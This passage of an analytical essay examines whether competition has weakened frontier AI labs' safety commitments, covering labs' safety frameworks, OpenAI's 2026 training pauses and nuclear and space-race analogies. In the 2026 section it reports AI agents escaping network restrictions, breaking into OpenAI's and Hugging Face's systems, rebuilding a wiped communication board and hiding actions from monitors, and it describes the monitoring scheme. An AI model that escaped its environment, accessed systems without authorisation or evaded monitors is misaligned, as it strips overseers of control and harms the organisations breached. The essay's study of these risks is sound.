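Misreading could also lead to violence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that peace depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that thought its rival was about to do so might attack first. If the attack were hidden, such as sabotage or a cyberattack, the victim might not know whom to blame, which would make it harder to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate.

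### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that talk of an AI race and an actual race could each encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. Contributors to a later series of Cambridge essays, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, go further. They argue that whether the idea of a race is accurate matters less than the fact that it can come true because people believe it.

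Whether talk about a rival can start a race depends on the incentives. AI Impacts distinguishes a situation that rewards racing from one in which people merely race. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference because each country races anyway. In an assurance game, a convincing story about a rival's plans can start a race that neither side wanted.

The claim also depends on talk of a race affecting what each government does. There is good evidence that American officials adopted this language and used it to justify their policies, but much less that the language, as opposed to the chip controls themselves, changed what China did. The most direct example comes from Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race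 for global dominance, made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China. This is one person's remark, but official documents would rarely record the effect it describes. Talk of a race in one country can weaken those arguing for caution in the other without changing that government's stated goals.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the language partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for scarce researchers and states such as China announced that they wanted to lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have competed for the same customers and investors if nobody in Washington had mentioned China. Fear of China probably did more to persuade the government not to slow these companies down than to make them hurry.

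## Has competition changed safety decisions at AI companies so far?

The US government has mostly let frontier AI developers set their own safety limits. If competition makes developers less careful, the effect should appear in the limits they choose and in whether they keep to them. Competition has changed a decision if the company would have been more cautious without rivals.

Nobody can directly observe whether competition changed a safety decision. If a developer tests a model for three weeks when it could have tested for six, it may have hurried because a competitor was about to release something better, but it may also have thought three weeks were enough or wanted the revenue sooner. Even the monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* accepts some danger, so competition accounts only for the danger beyond what a monopolist would accept.

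The best evidence would be an internal record, written at the time, of somebody moving a date or dropping a test because of a competitor. Companies seldom publish such records. What is public falls into four kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- Written rules that mention competitors. Companies choose the wording carefully, and critics can hold them to it. But a rule describes what a company may do, not what it has done.
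- Accounts from current and former staff. They saw some of the decisions from inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample.
- Changes in timing, such as shorter tests. Outsiders can sometimes measure these, but they have several possible causes.
- Statements by company heads. These cost little, and the speaker may gain from them. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

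### Safety rules that depend on competitors

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards it needs before it continues developing or releases a model with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. For a model at the "Critical" level, which creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt development until it has specified them.

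The framework also has a clause on competitors. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It sets four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done.
- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
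- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the shorter version for the public, applies only when a competitor releases such a system. In the full text, it also applies when a competitor develops one without releasing it.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company prevent few cyberattacks if anyone can already get help with them from another company's model. Still, the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

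The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each company can judge its own contribution to be small. Suppose one developer's careless release creates a 5 per cent chance of a severe attack each year, and four other developers could each add one percentage point by loosening their safeguards. Each may reasonably decide that a rise from 5 to 6 per cent is not meaningful, but if all four loosen their safeguards, the chance rises to about 9 per cent.

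The last condition limits the damage somewhat. If every developer had the same clause and kept to it, the least careful developer could never use it, because no other developer would have lower standards. Standards could fall towards that developer's level but not below it.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary safety decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so outsiders might not learn how much weight the group gave this factor.

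In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company took them. Whether Google adopted them might depend on whether other companies did.

Anthropic had pledged to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

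| Company | What may depend on competitors | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | The level of safeguards | A competitor builds or releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Whether to adopt some measures | Other developers do not adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic (2026) | Whether to pause | Anthropic lacks a significant lead |

Anthropic's pledge to pause only when it is well ahead will rarely require it to pause, because leads at the frontier have been so short. The pledge also doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when many models of AGI races predict the most danger. In an assurance game, a promise to stop regardless could have given competitors a reason to stop as well. But a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives them no such reason, and a weaker promise may at least be honest.

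Anthropic's change comes closest, among the public evidence, to showing a decision that would have been more cautious without rivals. The company already had the stricter rule and cited competitors' conduct as a reason for replacing it. However, the change is in what Anthropic promises, and it does not show that the company has since continued a project it would otherwise have stopped.

### Are the rules weak because of competition?

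Before Anthropic's change, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues think could let the whole industry lower its standards over time. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

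Inexperience is one innocent explanation for the low scores, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural in such a young field. It seems to explain some criteria better than others. For analysing and evaluating risks, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would still score only 39 per cent, so apparently nobody knows how to do it well. For governance, meaning who decides and who checks, such a company would score 75 per cent, but the median company scored 20 per cent. AI companies could copy the internal auditors and chief risk officers that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

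That gap may not come from competition either. Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The scores also measure only what companies have written, so a company that tests carefully but writes little would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal that one of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, wrote with others, and another group might weigh the criteria differently.

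OpenAI's 2025 revision also made changes with no obvious link to rivals. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as the use of AI in political manipulation, as a category with its own thresholds, because it did not think persuasion could cause sufficiently severe harm. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to another change, the removal of an explicit category for unidentified dangers. OpenAI would now revise the framework after discovering such a danger, which the essay argues is too late to serve the category's purpose. Views about which risks matter could explain both changes without any influence from competitors.

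### Less time for tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI allowed less than a week for safety checks on a model, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The two articles appeared within days of each other and may rely on the same report, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

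OpenAI gives a technical reason for testing faster. New methods let it improve a model without training a new one from scratch, so it releases models more often. It therefore relies more on automated tests, which it can run on every model, and orders slower "deep dives" when its safety committee wants more evidence. A small update to a model it has already studied for months may need only a few days of tests.

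But some tests cannot go faster. The deep dives include laboratory studies of whether a model helps people with biological work, and a week is hardly enough to recruit the participants. If a company sets the release date first and the automated tests leave a doubt, it must either delay the release or release the model without resolving the doubt. OpenAI's explanation also leaves open why it releases models so often. Competition is a plausible reason, since a company that waits six months to combine several improvements will be behind its rivals for much of that time. But frequent releases also please customers, so a company without rivals might choose them too.

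Companies have also sometimes released models without first publishing safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Outsiders cannot check a company's tests in time to influence a release if the document describing them comes out afterwards, though a late document does not prove that the tests themselves were late or poor.

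Changes in how companies organise safety work are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, a company might move such specialists into other teams to save money, speed up releases or involve them earlier in development. Of these motives, only speeding up releases would clearly be an effect of competition.

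### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 gave companies a much stronger reason to be careful. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had used to communicate, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

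On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how OpenAI had slowed down. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

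OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its announcement, however, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to two developments, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant that Astra alone would have required new safeguards.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The main events were:

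| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 18 August | It announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | It classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| 20 September | It pauses training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
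| 5 November | It releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to vetted customers |
| 18 November | It describes GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it is holding back |

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of its own AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before training resumed. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors. That leaves open the possibility of routes that are harder to use or that its monitors would detect.

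OpenAI itself decided when the danger had fallen enough to resume training. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

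### Did OpenAI keep to its own rule?

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified sufficient safeguards. To that extent, OpenAI kept its commitment with the August slowdown, and the written rule appears to have had an effect under heavy competition.

However, on 18 August OpenAI was still running some of Astra's training and tests because they met new security requirements, while many other tasks waited. This satisfied the rule only if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, which the framework had left blank. OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether they were enough.

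OpenAI was also late in updating the framework. It wrote in April 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) published another document in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, but kept the 2025 framework as the foundation. In August, it was only beginning to rewrite that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had a Critical model and was preparing to release it. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, but it was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

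So OpenAI's capabilities were ahead of its rules by at least several weeks. Competition may have caused this by speeding up development. But the company may also have misjudged how soon a model would reach the threshold, and a developer without competitors could make the same mistake.

### How much ground did the pauses cost?

A company shows more restraint if it gives up more by holding back. Judged by time alone, the two pauses gave up little, since they lasted 25 days in total. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch AI's index rises about one point in 25 days, which is less than its margin of error. OpenAI also continued some research and sold its existing models during at least part of that time.

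The lasting safeguards may put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage. The company now uses automated systems to monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in training and tests. These systems look for signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. With the same number of chips, a competitor that did no monitoring could therefore do about 20 per cent more of that work for as long as OpenAI kept monitoring, rather than for just two weeks.

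OpenAI may get some of this back. Customers want agents that don't attack other companies, and an agent that breaks into OpenAI's own systems is a danger to OpenAI. According to the framework, such a model could also undermine the company's ability to track all its other risks. Much of the danger in 2026 was therefore to OpenAI itself, and a purely self-interested company would have guarded against it. The pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up to prevent harm that fell only on others.

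OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder test of whether competition has changed safety decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cites it as an example of holding back a model when more time is needed to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. That autumn, Anthropic released models that first matched and then passed GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. A company that cared only about being first would have had a strong reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra then.

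OpenAI continued to release other models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI restricted access at first and planned to widen it over the following weeks. A restricted release is a compromise between stopping and racing, because it keeps the most dangerous abilities from most people while the company earns money from a few customers and lets them repair their software.

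### Restraint at other companies

Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

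Three developers held something back within a few months of one another. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which firms slow down without a law requiring it because the danger has become large enough for each of them. If that explains the developers' decisions, OpenAI's disclosure of its incident may have helped by showing the others how large the danger was.

Separate responses to similar accidents would explain these events at least as well as companies responding to one another's restraint. Each company had its own problem to fix, so each might have slowed down even if the others had not. They also resumed work or released models when they considered their own repairs sufficient, whereas the leader in the theoretical model waits until safety research or its competitor catches up.

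Outside scrutiny may also have contributed. Once the break-in at Hugging Face was public, OpenAI had to consider how customers, officials and its victims would react if it happened again. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such scrutiny can counteract pressure from rivals, but only when there is an incident that outsiders can see.

### How much does competition explain?

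Some safety decisions are easier to explain by inexperience than by competition. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs, and left out some tests in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after its agents escaped, which suggests that it learned from the incident and had not knowingly traded safety for speed. Still, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice rather than a limit of science. If OpenAI had moved more slowly, it might have understood the strange network traffic its engineers saw in May before starting the next round of tests.

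Cost is another explanation that would apply even without rivals. Monitoring uses chips, and skilled evaluators are expensive. But competition makes any given cost matter more, because a developer that pays it when its rivals don't also falls behind them. The two explanations therefore overlap, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributes.

Honest disagreement about risk probably explains some of the differences within and between companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether its models are aligned, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He has stayed, whereas Jacob Coxon resigned over what he saw as a race towards self-improving systems. People with similar fears can disagree about whether it is better to work at a frontier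 developer or leave. In their accounts, neither man identifies a particular test that a company skipped because of a competitor.

But disagreement cannot explain why people would go faster than they think is wise. In September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories said that capabilities were improving too quickly and that no laboratory could slow down alone. If they meant it, inexperience and optimism do not fully explain their pace, and competition is the most natural explanation. They may have exaggerated their helplessness, since a company can slow down somewhat on its own, as OpenAI did. The statement also makes them look better, because it blames their speed on their competitors.

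The evidence that competition has affected what companies promise is fairly strong. OpenAI and Google made some safeguards conditional on what others do, and Anthropic gave up an unconditional pledge. Competition has probably also shortened tests by making releases more frequent, but the public evidence for this is thin and mainly concerns one company. There is no comparable evidence that a company has lowered an existing safeguard on a particular model because a rival had done so. OpenAI's clause would require it to announce such a step, and the company's long account of the August slowdown describes only stricter safeguards.

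The pauses are evidence against the strongest claim, that a developer in a close race can never stop. OpenAI stopped twice when its own systems were in danger, and restarted within weeks each time. It is still untested whether a developer would pause for a year if a danger required it but had not yet caused a visible accident.

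## What do the nuclear and space races show?

AI companies have so far paused for weeks at a time, after accidents in their own systems. States have run longer races for higher stakes, and several of these are over, so historians can compare what each side feared with what its rival was doing. Three tests help to judge how closely such a race resembles a race to AGI:

- Does the order of arrival matter? If the runner-up does nearly as well as the winner, rivals have little reason to give up safety for speed.
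- Would a catastrophe strike everyone? If a rival's accident would destroy a competitor too, holding back does not protect it.
- Can rivals see each other's progress? A competitor that cannot see its rival holding back has no reason to hold back in return.

### The fear of a German bomb

In 1938, chemists in Nazi Germany discovered that uranium atoms can be split. Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other physicists who had left Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and many people thought the Germans might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943, a year before America's would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what he knew. The warning also supported his request for faster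 work.

That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. Its physicists continued small-scale research on reactors. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes them as increasingly worried about an American bomb. Physicists on both sides feared that the other side would build a bomb, but only the Allies thought they could finish one in time to use it.

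By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. The British had an informant in German scientific publishing and could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. They saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an American bomb, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

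There was a case for his caution. If stopping while Germany secretly continued would have been 100 times as bad as continuing needlessly, it was better to continue as long as the chance of a secret German project was above about 1 per cent. Spies could hardly have ruled out a risk that small. But a government can use the same argument to justify almost any race against a rival whose work it cannot see.

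Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

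### Why the work went on

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, eight months after Goudsmit's finding and two months after Germany surrendered. The project had begun as protection against a German bomb, but by then the target was Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

In *Rotblat Account*, part of a 1985 essay, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat explains why he left Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. At a dinner there in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally, though Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked him but that he left because of the news about the German programme. The writer knew of no other scientist who left for that reason.

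Rotblat discussed with colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

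Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and his departure could not encourage anyone else to leave. A white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on a 2018 meeting about coordination between great powers. It recommends studying the nuclear case for this sort of evidence about how willing people are to do dangerous work, and whether they can raise an alarm that leads somebody to intervene.

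The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. It argues that better intelligence would have freed resources for the rest of the war, since the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. It also argues that the American effort brought the Soviet bomb forward, because Soviet spies stole the designs. The case for racing was therefore much weaker in 1944 than in 1942, but by then the people in charge had other reasons to finish.

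### Could the bomb have set the air on fire?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. This would have been a catastrophe in the sense used in models of AGI races.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, dismissed the idea immediately. Compton took it more seriously. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, he said that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and that work should stop if there was even a slight chance of it. Compton had warned of German bombs in 1943 and badly wanted to win, but he thought a catastrophe would be worse than losing.

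Teller and his colleague Emil Konopinski did the calculations, and Cloyd Marvin helped with the version they wrote up in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out.

Where they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example about how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest at about a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the bomb tested in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

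Their conclusion was correct. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that by the day of the 1945 test, physicists already knew the bomb could not destroy the world, and Fermi took bets on whether it would as a joke.

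The way they reached this conclusion was less reassuring. The people who checked the danger worked in secret and were colleagues of those building the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, later wrote that he had found no evidence that they told the civilian government about the danger. The 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Bomb designers could also make serious errors. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

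In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who did not work on nuclear weapons, objected to a planned underwater test because he feared it might ignite the sea. He wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

The example is partly encouraging because people stopped to calculate whether their own bomb would kill them, even though they thought their lives depended on winning the race. But they could calculate this because they understood the forces between nuclei well. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether an AGI would escape its makers' control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that researchers know how to build ever smarter systems but not how to understand or control them reliably.

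### The deaths on Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In the race to the moon, almost all the value lay in arriving first. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the Soviet space programme constantly concerned American presidents, who saw it as a threat to both national security and American prestige. But an accident would kill only the crew and perhaps some people nearby.

On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so they could not get out in time. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel.

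Some evidence suggests that haste contributed to the fire. President Kennedy had set a deadline of the end of the decade, and in 1965 the head of the Apollo programme criticised the spacecraft's manufacturer for both delays and poor quality. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. But NASA had also used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed spacecraft without a fire, so familiarity may explain the mistake just as well as haste. The official inquiry identified the dangerous conditions in the cabin but could not establish exactly what started the fire.

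Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews. All three uncrewed test flights of the new spacecraft had gone badly wrong. Launching a person after three failures suggests that the Soviet Union was under pressure to catch up.

Some of the best-known claims about the flight are doubtful. In one popular account, engineers had listed 203 faults, and Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space, tried to take Komarov's place to save him. This story comes mainly from what a former KGB officer recalled three decades later, and historians of the Soviet programme do not consider it reliable. Accounts also differ on how hard Soviet leaders pressed for a launch before the May Day holiday.

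After the accidents, both countries stopped flying crews for about a year and a half and redesigned their spacecraft. The United States still landed on the moon in 1969. Neither country needed an agreement with the other to pause, because each had an obvious fault to repair and would have lost more crews by ignoring it. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 had a similar cause. But if an accident strikes everyone at once, there is no opportunity to learn from it.

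### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. They feared that the Soviets could use this "missile gap" to blackmail the United States or destroy its bombers on the ground.

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, one of the secret assessments it has since published, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers by the middle of 1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range. By that summer, the official figure was 50 to 100, and a memorandum published by the State Department called even this "probably too high". Different agencies' figures then ranged from "a few" to 125. In September came what the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long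 Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) describes as a "sharp downward revision":

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | 140–200 |
| Official estimate, summer 1961 | 50–100 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| First-generation launchers, according to the 1963 estimate | 4 |

The State Department published another copy of the September estimate that includes the dissent. The 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 missiles, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats Ellsberg's claim that it counted "exactly four". Four matches the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), which found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers. By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, so the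 gap was in America's favour.

Aerial and satellite photographs later corrected the mistake. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the earlier estimates as reasonable although wrong. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates because it would operate any missiles built in response, but it may also have believed them. The build-up continued after the correction, and the United States had deployed more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967.

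American analysts then made the opposite mistake during the 1960s. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they tended to underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, because they did not realise how much its leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. Satellite images could show how many launchers existed, but not what Soviet leaders intended to build next.

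### Cheating that nobody could see

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

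In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the programme also produced smallpox, which does. A smallpox leak could have caused a disaster far beyond Soviet borders.

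The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but some people in the Soviet programme did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that they were not. If others thought as he did, American restraint had little effect because nobody in Moscow could confirm it. However, the Soviet leadership may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

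### From the Baruch Plan to the INF Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' atomic energy commission, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority would own or manage uranium mines and nuclear plants and could inspect any country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only once the system was working.

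The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or to allow such wide inspections. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether either side seriously wanted an agreement.

Forty-one years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. For 13 years, each country could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice and station inspectors full-time at the gates of one of its factories.

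Checking compliance was much easier in 1987 than in 1946, when nobody could have searched the whole Soviet Union for hidden laboratories. By 1987, both sides had long experience of watching missiles by satellite, and missiles are large objects that troops must move and practise with. The treaty also banned all missiles within the ranges it covered, so finding a single one would prove a violation. If it had allowed each side 100 missiles, inspectors would have had to find and count them all.

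The two countries' interests had changed too. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its chance of building a bomb while the United States still had some. In 1987 both sides had the missiles in question, and neither risked much by giving them up because each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had extra reasons to agree, because American missiles in West Germany could hit its territory within minutes and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms.

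Even then, openness had limits. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any site at any time, but they withdrew the demand when the Soviet side accepted it, partly because American companies and intelligence agencies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

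### How well do the comparisons fit?

None of these cases resembles a race to AGI on all three tests:

| Case | Does the order of arrival matter? | Would a catastrophe strike everyone? | Can rivals see each other's progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Disputed | Yes, in the models | Released systems yes, internal ones mostly no |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | Only if the air could have ignited | Hardly at all |
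| Race to the moon | Yes, for prestige | No | The American programme yes, the Soviet one partly |
| Missile gap | Officials feared so | Yes, in a nuclear war | Poorly, until satellites |
| Soviet biological weapons | Little | Possibly, with a contagious disease | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, and the United States was already first | Not yet, with so few bombs | Hardly at all |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No, both already had the missiles | Yes, in a nuclear war | Yes |

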